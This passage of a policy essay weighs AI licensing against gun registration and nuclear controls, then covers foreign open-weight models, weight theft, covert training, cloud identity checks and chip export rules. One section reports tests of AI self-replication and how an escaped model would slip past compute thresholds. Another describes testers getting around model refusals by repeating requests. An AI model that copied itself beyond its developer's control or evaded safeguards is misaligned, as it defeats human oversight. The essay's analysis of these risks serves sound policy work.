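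A large data centre is also much harder to hide than a gun. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips would need about 100 megawatts if each chip, with its cooling, drew one kilowatt. That is as much as some 80,000 American homes use, and it requires a building, a grid connection and many suppliers who know about it. But a developer does not need so many chips to reach New York's threshold for an AI model. With 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 percent of full speed, the training run would take

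$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^7\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 290 days. That run would draw around ten megawatts, and the developer could rent the chips in a data centre that also serves other customers. The building would be visible but the run would not. Here the best source is the cloud company, which knows its customer much as a gun dealer does.

Refusing to register is also riskier for a company than for an individual. Gun owners in Connecticut could keep the secret to themselves, and most faced almost no risk. At a frontier developer, hundreds of employees would know about a large model, and any of them could tell the state. A publicly traded company must also disclose serious legal risks to investors, and its directors may face lawsuits if they hide one. Private laboratories have fewer such duties, but they still need investors and customers, who are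 likely to ask whether the company obeys the law.

Companies may still refuse to register on principle, as some gun owners did. The lawyer who obtained New York's gun figures called the low numbers a "massive act of civil disobedience", and many local officials sympathised. AI developers could get similar support from a federal government that opposes state AI laws. But a large company would probably go to court instead of hiding, so officials would still know its name. Quiet avoidance is more likely among developers close to a threshold. A developer could stop training just below 10^26 operations, much as some Illinois owners fitted a removable part to make their rifles legal.

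A register of who has a model seems harder to keep complete than a register of gun owners, because people can share model weights and still keep them, whereas a gun owner who gives a rifle away no longer has it. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single portable drive. Within days, a complete register could come to cover only a small fraction of the people who have the model.

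### Which AI actors are dealers and which are silent owners

Large commercial developers resemble gun dealers. They are few, they have offices and customers, and they would lose far more by hiding than by registering. Cloud companies and data centre operators also resemble dealers, and their customer records could help estimate how many AI developers have failed to register, as background checks did for gun owners in Connecticut. The high rate of non-registration among gun owners is therefore a poor reason to expect the leading AI companies not to register.

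People who steal model weights, people who download open-weight models and small teams that fine-tune them in private resemble gun owners who don't register. Most downloaders and small teams have no duty to register under New York's law. If a legislature extended the duty to everyone with a copy of a powerful model, it should expect compliance closer to that of Connecticut's gun owners than to that of gun dealers.

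A laboratory without revenue that rents its computers lies between the two groups. Outsiders may not recognise it as a frontier developer, but its cloud supplier can identify it from billing records. Requiring the supplier to report large training runs would probably catch such a laboratory, which a rule relying on self-declaration might miss. Congress took a similar approach to machine guns in 1968, when it put the duty to register on the person transferring the weapon. The approach fails once people can get the weights from one another, because no supplier is left to report.

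## What civil nuclear licensing did and did not stop

Before sellers of nuclear materials hand anything over, they must make sure that the buyer may lawfully have it. Congress gave sellers of machine guns a similar duty in 1968. The nuclear duty is part of a larger system of domestic licences, export licences and international inspections. Several proposals for AI borrow from that system, which is old enough to have a record of both failures and successes.

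### Licences at home, licences for export and inspections

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power stations and the commercial use of radioactive materials, for instance in machines that treat cancer or find flaws in welds. By 2022 it had passed much of the licensing of materials to 39 state governments. A licence specifies which materials its holder may have and how much.

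*Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, explains that controls on radioactive sources become stricter as the danger rises. An international scale ranks these sources from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. Holders must report every transfer of a category 1 or 2 source to a national tracking system by the end of the next business day. The system does not cover category 3 sources, although they can also cause permanent injury.

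Companies that want to sell sensitive nuclear equipment abroad need an export licence from their own government. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary association of exporting countries, agrees on lists of goods that its members should control. Some, such as precision machine tools, are dual-use goods that ordinary factories also buy. Each member has to enforce the lists through its own laws.

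The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in countries that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check whether any has gone missing. In simplified form, they calculate

$$M = B + R - S - E.$$

B is the amount at a site at the start of a period, R is what the site received, S is what it shipped out, and E is what inspectors find at the end. A site that starts with 500 kilograms, receives 200, ships 150 and has 540 left must explain where 10 kilograms went.

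Licence holders in the United States have a good record of protecting dangerous radioactive sources from theft. NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Comments on Draft Government Accountability Office Report GAO-22-103441*, a June 2022 letter, counts 34 thefts, acts of sabotage and acts of vandalism since January 1990. None involved category 1 material, 30 involved category 2 and four involved category 3. The holders or the authorities recovered the material in 29 cases. In one case, in April 2019, a technician in Arizona stole three devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, meant to release their contents at a shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff.

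The NRC compiled these figures to defend its own rules, and nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without licences. Still, about one incident a year is a low rate for a country with some 22,000 licences for radioactive materials in 2007.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German company that uses centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. His job gave him access to the centrifuge designs, and similar machines can make material for bombs. *Peddling Peril*, by the physicist David Albright, describes how Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, just as the Dutch authorities were becoming suspicious of him. The first failure was therefore in staff security at a known company in a lawful industry. Export officials and international inspectors had little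 chance to stop him because he took mainly information.

Pakistan's industry was too weak to build centrifuges from the designs alone, so Khan set up a network to buy equipment and expertise abroad, especially in Europe. Pakistan had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had no general right to inspect its nuclear sites, so export licensing was the remaining check. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) explains that the network used complicated shipping routes to hide the real buyer and purpose from suppliers and intelligence agencies.

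The network later began to sell as well as buy. Khan named Iran, Libya and North Korea as his main customers:

- **Iran** received designs and sample centrifuges after an offer in 1987, and two containers of surplus Pakistani machines in the mid-1990s.
- **Iraq** received an offer in October 1990. Officials in its weapons programme suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which they later said never came.
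- **Libya** bought its first centrifuges in 1997 and then ordered a complete plant with 10,000 more, along with a workshop to make spare parts.
- **North Korea** denied having a centrifuge programme, but Albright and Hinderstein think the evidence strongly suggests that it received parts.

Libya's order required about a million parts, which the network decided to make outside Pakistan, using workshops in Turkey, South Africa and Malaysia. Turkey and South Africa belonged to the NSG, so their companies could buy from other members with almost no check on how they would use the goods. Malaysia was outside the group. Machine tools for the Libyan workshop came mainly from Europe, and some were good enough for the job but not on the dual-use control list. Most of the goods that investigators later found in Libya had passed through Dubai's free-trade zone, where officials checked little. Khan also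 owned a company in Dubai and had offered to buy supplies for Iraq through it.

The Malaysian manufacturer, Scomi Precision Engineering, shows how little a seller may know. Khan's partner B.S.A. Tahir ordered the parts. According to Dawn, the Malaysian police accepted that Tahir had lied about their purpose and that the company believed the business was legitimate. VOA reported that Malaysian officials described the parts as generic, with many possible non-nuclear uses. The police findings call for some caution because the prime minister's son was the main shareholder in the company's parent group. But Albright and Hinderstein also found that many of the network's suppliers did not know what they were making and had little reason to ask.

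International inspectors did no better. Iran and Libya had both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not declare what they had bought. Inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, about sixteen years after Khan's first offer.

Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, so ignorance of who he was does not fully explain the failure. When the United States complained, Pakistan usually denied the accusations, and Washington could not or would not produce enough evidence to persuade it. Pakistan's government was also reluctant to act against Khan because he ran the programme that made most of the explosive material for its bombs. Another government could be similarly reluctant to act against an AI developer on which its security depends.

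How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed. FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network* summarises a thesis by Christopher Clary that traces the network to the Pakistani state's own purchasing operation. A report discussed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the government should have known what such an important official was doing. Weiss, reviewing Albright's book, sees considerable evidence of approval at the highest levels. If he is right, Pakistani licensing could not have stopped the exports, because the government that would have issued the licences had approved them.

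Intelligence work finally brought down the network. In early October 2003, American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-registered ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, to an Italian port. They seized centrifuge parts from Malaysia but missed many Turkish parts on board. On 10 November, the CIA and MI6 asked the Malaysian police for help, according to a statement by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004).

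Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. It handed over detailed drawings of a nuclear weapon. Khan confessed in February 2004 and received a conditional pardon. MacCalman (2016) notes in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* that very few members of the network have been successfully prosecuted, although it had links to middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries.

In *Unraveling the A.Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Albright and Hinderstein (2005) call the failure of nuclear controls to expose Khan's network its most disturbing aspect. But they also think that Iran and Libya would have made much less progress without Khan, which suggests that the controls had largely closed off ordinary suppliers to both countries. By December 2003, six years after its first purchase, Libya had received many parts from its order for 10,000 centrifuges, but not enough to assemble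 complete machines.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the later repairs

Inspectors had already learned in Iraq that relying on declarations was dangerous. Iraq passed routine IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings Iraq had not declared for inspection. The accounts for the declared material could therefore balance while secret work went on nearby.

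The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it has to declare more of its nuclear activities, including some research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. But each country decides whether to accept the Protocol, and neither Iran nor Libya had it in force while Khan was supplying them. Iran signed it in December 2003 and stopped applying it in 2006.

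The Protocol also requires reports on exports of equipment made specifically for nuclear use. Albright and Hinderstein argue that reports on dual-use goods would be more useful, because a smuggler is more likely to obtain such goods with a real export licence and a false statement about their use.

The discovery of the Khan network led to further reforms, which matched some of its methods better than others:

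| What happened | What failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Khan obtained designs at a URENCO subcontractor | staff security at a lawful operator | no later reform could recall the copies |
| The network bought equipment that was not on control lists | export licensing | NSG members agreed in May 2004 to adopt powers to block unlisted goods that might be for a nuclear weapons programme |
| Workshops in Turkey and South Africa made parts | enforcement by NSG members | leading members became reluctant to admit more countries until existing ones enforced the rules |
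| A Malaysian factory made parts and Dubai let them through | export law outside the NSG | UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of April 2004 required every country to have effective export controls |
| Iran and Libya did not declare their purchases | inspection of declared sites | pressure grew on all countries to accept the Additional Protocol |

Governments also expanded the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which they cooperate to intercept shipments. The failure to find the Turkish parts on the *BBC China* shows how much interception depends on good intelligence.

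Resolution 1540 applies to every UN member, but many countries lack the officials and expertise to enforce it. The power to block unlisted goods helps only if somebody suspects the buyer. If the Malaysian manufacturer believed Tahir's story, it would have had no reason to alert anyone.

### Investigators who posed as buyers

GAO tested how well the American system deals with buyers who lie about themselves. In its first major test of the licensing process, its investigators created two companies that existed only on paper (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007, *Nuclear Security*). In February 2007 one applied to the NRC for a licence and the other to a state.

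An NRC examiner phoned nine days later to ask for corrections. The examiner also asked the company to promise to return its machines to its office between jobs. The investigators agreed, although the company had no office. The licence arrived by post about four weeks after the application. The investigators then removed its limit on quantity and faxed the altered version to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered twice as many machines as the investigators had requested, with a discount. Together the machines would have contained a category 3 quantity of radioactive material.

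The state examiner, by contrast, said she would visit the company before granting a licence, and the investigators withdrew. The NRC's guidance suggested such a visit as one possible check, which examiners could skip if they saw nothing suspicious.

The NRC suspended this type of licensing while it looked for a remedy. NRC (2007) then announced that new applicants would receive a visit or have to appear in person. It also called the risk small, comparing the radiation from the bomb GAO had described to that from a CAT scan. An independent panel blamed the published guidance for revealing to the investigators what the agency would check, and recommended removing details that could help dishonest applicants, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008).

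That recommendation is awkward for AI licensing, where secret criteria caused so much trouble in June 2026. A regulator can resolve most of the conflict by publishing the standard applicants must meet while keeping some of its checks unannounced, as *Certified Safe* proposes for repeat experiments.

In the second test described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three fictitious companies and rented empty premises for them. Officials visited all three. The visits ended two of the applications, but the third official accepted the investigators' assurances without looking closely at the business, and that company got a licence. GAO used it to obtain agreements to buy enough category 3 material to make up a category 2 quantity.

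In the third test GAO bypassed the regulator and used forged licences. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports five shell companies in four states. Two American sellers delivered category 3 material, one in November 2021 and the other in March 2022. The investigators refused the packages on arrival so that the shippers would take them back. A foreign seller asked the state whether the licence was real, although American rules did not require it to. The state alerted the FBI, and GAO abandoned the purchase.

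Across the first two tests, regulators licensed two of five fictitious companies. Four applications involved a visit or the prospect of one, which stopped three of them. The sample is far too small to estimate how often real criminals would succeed, but it does show the value of visiting applicants.

They also help explain why the theft record is much better than the test results. A real company with a licence has premises, staff and a business to lose, so it has good reasons to guard its material and report a theft. A licence does little to stop an impostor unless an official looks into the business or the seller checks the licence with its issuer.

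Buyers also avoided the stricter checks by buying in small amounts. A seller must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator, or through an official database, before supplying category 1 or 2 material. Category 2 begins at ten times the category 3 minimum, so two purchases of six times that minimum would each be in category 3 but together would be in category 2. Similarly, two companies could split a training run so that neither reaches the compute threshold.

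The NRC agreed in 2022 that sellers should have to verify category 3 licences with the regulator, but it declined to order this immediately. It argued that GAO had concentrated on the damage a dirty bomb could do, without properly considering how likely an attack was or what protections already existed. GAO replied that a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, involving less than a category 3 quantity of radioactive material, led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs. The NRC has a fair point about probability, but it considers only deaths and health effects from radiation when it sets these security rules, and so leaves out the cleanup and evacuation costs that make even a small dirty bomb attractive to a terrorist.

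The NRC's staff drafted a verification rule, but in March 2024 the commissioners announced that they were "unable to reach a decision" (Federal Register, 2024). They had split two to two, as an earlier commission had in 2009 over whether to track category 3 sources nationally. Commissioner Wright voted against the stricter checks on transfers (*Radioactive Source Security and Accountability Rulemaking*). Existing rules already require sellers to verify a buyer's licence, as the NRC has since pointed out, but a seller can comply by obtaining a copy of the licence, which is what GAO forged.

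GAO reported that by March 2026 the NRC had not acted further on the verification rule and had postponed testing features, such as QR codes, that would make licences harder to forge. GAO also found that a bill to require stronger checks had not moved since it was introduced in February 2025. In June 2026, 19 years after the first test, GAO again asked the NRC's chairman to fix the problem (*Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026).

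An AI register can easily avoid this mistake. The proof of registration that Hadfield and colleagues had in mind could be as easy to forge as a radioactive materials licence. Customers should instead check the government's list, which New York already has to publish. Checking the list would expose a company that falsely claims to be registered, but not one that impersonates a registered developer. To catch impersonation, the customer would also have to contact the developer through an address the customer knows to be genuine.

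### Nuclear material, model weights and chips

The nuclear comparison fails when the inspectors' accounting equation is applied to AI, because the equation cannot detect copying. Suppose a developer has one copy of a model's weights at the beginning and end of the year, and a thief makes another copy in between. B and E are both 1 and R and S are both 0, so M is 0 and nothing is missing, even though the thief has the model. Unlike weights, nuclear material is scarce, gives off radiation that detectors can sometimes pick up, and leaves a gap when someone removes it.

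Model weights resemble Khan's centrifuge designs in that both can be copied. Albright and Hinderstein call his library of designs and manuals the key to the network's success and warn that copies could become the core of a new one. But Khan's customers still had to obtain huge numbers of precise parts, and governments could intercept the shipments. Someone with copied weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it.

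The computers themselves fit the nuclear comparison much better. A data centre that starts with 10,000 advanced chips, receives 2,000, sends away 500 and ends with 11,400 must account for the 100 missing chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many of the steps in making advanced AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

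Belfield proposes using that concentration to build an international system. Governments would require notice of large training runs and might eventually approve them in advance, and an International AI Agency would check national regulators. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments an incentive to join, and a developer that refused oversight at home could also lose access to large numbers of chips. Khan's network bought parts from dozens of small suppliers who knew little about the final product. A chip manufacturer knows what its product can do, but it may not know where a smuggler takes the chips after the first sale.

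Chip controls are much better at limiting who can train a model than who can run one. The training run in the firearms comparison needed 10,000 chips for about 290 days. The 800-gigabyte model in that comparison would fit on ten 80-gigabyte chips, and a few more would leave room for the calculations. An agreement that made 10,000 chips hard to collect could still leave a dozen easy to get for someone who had stolen a model or downloaded an open-weight one.

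Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much less useful if developers found significantly more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many sites. Since the compute needed for an existing capability keeps falling, a chip agreement would be most useful against new rivals at the frontier and would gradually become less effective at restricting older capabilities.

Inspectors would also have to look beyond the data centres a developer declares, or they could repeat the mistake nuclear inspectors made in Iraq. To find undeclared ones, they would need chip manufacturers' sales records. Even then, they could account only for chips, not for a copy of the weights made before their first visit.

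## Developers beyond the reach of a national licence

Licensing, like nuclear inspection, works best on those who have declared themselves. A licence does not bind a company that trains its models abroad, someone who downloads or steals a model, a project that hides from the regulator, or an AI system that acts without its developer's permission. A government can influence some of these cases through the companies it licenses, but to reach the others it must also impose duties on cloud companies and chip exporters.

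### Foreign developers

A government can stop a foreign company from selling a model in its market, and New York's register would cover a large foreign developer that deploys a frontier model in the state. Neither measure stops the company from training the model at home or publishing the weights, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Against these developers, a domestic licence can only help until one of them matches the model that the licensed company is guarding.

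Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months. The lag between open and closed models is only a rough measure of foreign progress, because some American companies publish weights and some Chinese companies don't.

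For nonproliferation, dangerous skills matter more than general scores. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes tests of these models' hacking skills. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models from most of 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it used only a few such networks, and none had active defenders.

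These periods are short by legal standards. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order would hold back a dangerous model for about four and a half months. By then, anyone might be able to download a foreign model with similar abilities.

The lag may not stay this short. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months. The tests differ, so these results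 don't prove that the gap is growing.

Even a law that applied worldwide could miss some of these models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the EU and New York thresholds. The model scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150 with perhaps eleven times as much training compute. Epoch labels the GPT-5 compute figure speculative, and distillation may explain part of the difference. Still, a foreign developer close behind the frontier may not need a training run large enough to cross either threshold.

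### Downloaded weights

When a company keeps a model's weights to itself, every request passes through computers it controls, so it can look for misuse, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can do none of this to their copies. A recall would remove only the copies that people were willing to delete, and anyone who kept one could make more.

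Before publishing a model, developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI says users with the weights can often easily reverse that training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attack development or offensive operations.

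Running these models is also cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A licence that forbids domestic developers to publish weights doesn't affect weights that foreign companies have published. A ban on possessing those weights would run into the same problem as the gun registers, because many people would have copies and could easily hide them. The American government's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open-weight models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

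A ban on publishing any model's weights would also take a useful tool from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July break-in. Companies can run open-weight models without sending private data to anyone, and safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. These benefits are a reason to limit a publication ban to models with dangerous abilities.

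### Stolen weights

A licence does more against theft, because it can bind the company that holds the model weights. RAND has defined five levels of security for weights. At the third, a company could probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and the highest levels are meant for attacks by states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level. That may no longer be true, but it shows why a regulator might not want to leave security to the companies.

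A security condition could start at the third level and rise as models become more capable. Belfield expects companies would eventually need help from their country's intelligence agencies to withstand a foreign state.

A licence could limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. An 800-gigabyte model takes less than two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed, it takes more than seven days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building, so the licence would need conditions on staff and premises too.

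These measures protect only the weights that licensed companies hold. Once a thief has a copy, the government is in the same position as with a downloaded model, except that it may not know who has it.

### Covert projects at home

A developer who trains in secret breaks a licensing law, but officials still have to find the project, and its size determines how hard that is. The table assumes chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, run at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days and draw one kilowatt each, including cooling. Epoch estimated the compute figures for the two models, and the one for Grok 4 is speculative.

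| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | about 1,700 | 1.7 megawatts |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | about 2,900 | 2.9 megawatts |
| New York threshold | 10^26 | about 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | about 145,000 | 145 megawatts |

A secret training run on the scale of Grok 4 would need one of the largest data centres in the country, and future frontier runs should be even harder to hide. Belfield cites a projection that a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

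Training runs near New York's threshold are harder to find. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded ten megawatts. Only a minority contained AI chips, but nobody knew how many. Officials could check a few hundred sites if they had a list.

A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would draw too little power to stand out. Secret projects are therefore much more likely to reproduce recent capabilities than to overtake the leading companies. A licensing requirement helps a little by making these projects illegal, which gives employees and suppliers a clear offence to report.

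### AI systems acting without authorisation

An AI system might copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control and keep running there. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the skills this would require. The best models' success rate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

Those tests used simplified tasks, and AISI had found no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously, so the 60 percent is not the probability that a model would escape. OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers in July 2026, but that is different from copying their own weights and continuing to run elsewhere.

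A fine can't deter an AI system in the way it deters a company, so a licence has to work through the developer. The licence conditions that help are mostly the same ones that protect against theft: secure weights, limits on outgoing data and isolated tests. If a system escaped with its weights, the compute thresholds in licensing laws would not help to find it. A system running on a dozen chips at 40 percent of full speed would use about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, less than 1 percent of what Epoch estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

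### Identity checks at cloud companies

A government that wants to find unregistered developers can start with the companies that rent them chips. Egan and Heim propose a know-your-customer check for anyone who rents enough compute to train a frontier model, similar to the rules that require banks to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones.

The cloud company would not have to read a customer's code or data. It already counts chip-hours for its bills, and it can turn them into operations:

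$$C = \text{chip-hours} \times 3600 \times \text{operations per second}.$$

Egan and Heim suggest a starting threshold around the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A customer using chips that perform 10^15 operations a second would reach it after 5.8 million chip-hours, or about 24 days on 10,000 chips. The cloud company would warn customers at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off any who reached it without completing the check.

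The check would cover the customer's incorporation, directors, owners and purpose. Cloud companies would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those with unclear funding or those who wanted far more compute than the leading models needed. The government could then tell the cloud company to stop serving them. This would give the government more control than it has over exported chips, which nobody can switch off remotely unless the manufacturer has built in that ability.

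Cloud customers could try to stay below the threshold by splitting their purchases among companies. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some bank customers responded by splitting their cash into smaller amounts. A developer who bought 45 percent of the threshold from each of three cloud companies would have 135 percent without triggering a warning. The companies would have to share customer information to notice this. Egan and Heim warn that competition law might restrict such sharing, so Congress may have to permit it.

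The banking rules also needed enforcement. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. This fits the evidence from paper mills, where one fine changed the behaviour of many firms.

These checks would miss customers of foreign cloud companies. They would also miss developers with their own chips, unless the government extended the duty to them. An escaped AI system renting a dozen chips would stay far below the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest combining their scheme with light identity checks on all cloud customers, which would give officials some chance of noticing such a system.

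### Export licences for chips and weights

Export licences reach foreign developers more directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also put the weights of the most advanced models under export control. A company would have needed to check the government's rules before moving such a model to a data centre abroad, but someone stealing the weights would have ignored them.

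The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that data centres then multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power to train models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the withdrawal formal on 19 November 2026. The new rule also removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department can presumably still stop a particular company from sharing a model, since its letter to Anthropic in June relied on other powers.

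The new chip rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres and exporters have to check who owns their customers. Services that recommend products or videos are exempt. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

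The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit corresponds to about 750 chips. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips would take a little over seven months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's. The rule therefore covers much smaller projects than New York's register does.

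The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction. That exception may be a weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

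The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that China condemned the restrictions and hinted at retaliation. A domestic licence is unlikely to cause such a dispute, because it doesn't restrict foreign companies in their own countries.

### Chip smuggling

Smugglers had already evaded the earlier chip controls. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the largest case with a published value, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of sending $510 million of Nvidia-powered servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* describes the alleged methods, which included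 showing dummy servers to inspectors and loosening labels with a hairdryer.

Taiwan is prosecuting nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 74 servers that allegedly went to China and another 56 that the coast guard seized. Nvidia says it found no sign that its employee knew of the scheme, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*.

Even these quantities could support large training runs. If each of the 74 servers held eight chips, the shipment contained about 600, enough for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about nine months. GZERO Media values those servers at roughly $40 million. At the same price per chip, the Super Micro shipments would have contained about 7,500 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over a year.

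Investigations take a long time. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024. By late November 2026 the government had blacklisted it but announced no criminal charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia, which they regard as a witness and not a target.

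Licensed exports are also a route to China, and a larger one than smuggling. Head Topics cites licensing data from a House committee showing that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about 1,500 times the estimated number in the Taiwanese case. The approved chips were not the most advanced, but export licensing can't contain a capability if the government grants licences this freely.

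### Chip supply in return for regulation

Belfield's proposed agreement would make a country's access to advanced chips depend on its rules for AI developers. Under such an agreement, Chinese companies could have received their 900,000 chips only if China had first accepted rules for its developers and inspections to check compliance.

The agreement would begin with a register of chips. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. Each advanced chip would have its own number, and every seller and owner would report transfers. Random audits would follow, and whoever last held a missing chip would be held responsible for it.

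Future chips could help prove their own location. An inspector would send a coded question to a chip and time the answer, which takes longer to arrive from farther away. A dummy server couldn't answer. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless their permission to run is regularly renewed, which would make a stolen chip much less useful.

Belfield discusses three objections: that restrictions encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips, that an agreement would divide countries into those that may have advanced AI and those that may not, and that China could see it as hostile. He replies that existing export controls already encourage smuggling and rival chips, and that his plan at least offers excluded countries a way to join. He also wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered smuggling relatively small. Smuggling cases since then make those assessments harder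 to accept, though they also strengthen the argument for a chip register.

China's cooperation would be the hardest to secure. Its developers have come within months of the frontier, so they may see little reason to accept inspections in return for chips, particularly if they can buy, rent or smuggle enough chips without being inspected. The offer would be more persuasive if future models needed far more compute and exporting countries enforced their export controls consistently.

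### Whether the additions are still minimal

Each of these additions gives duties to people whom registration and licensing leave alone.

| Addition | Who takes on new duties | Whom it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | cloud companies and their largest customers | unregistered developers who rent chips |
| Export licences for chips | exporters, chip manufacturers and data centres abroad | foreign developers |
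| Chip register and audits | every seller and owner of advanced chips | smugglers and some covert projects |
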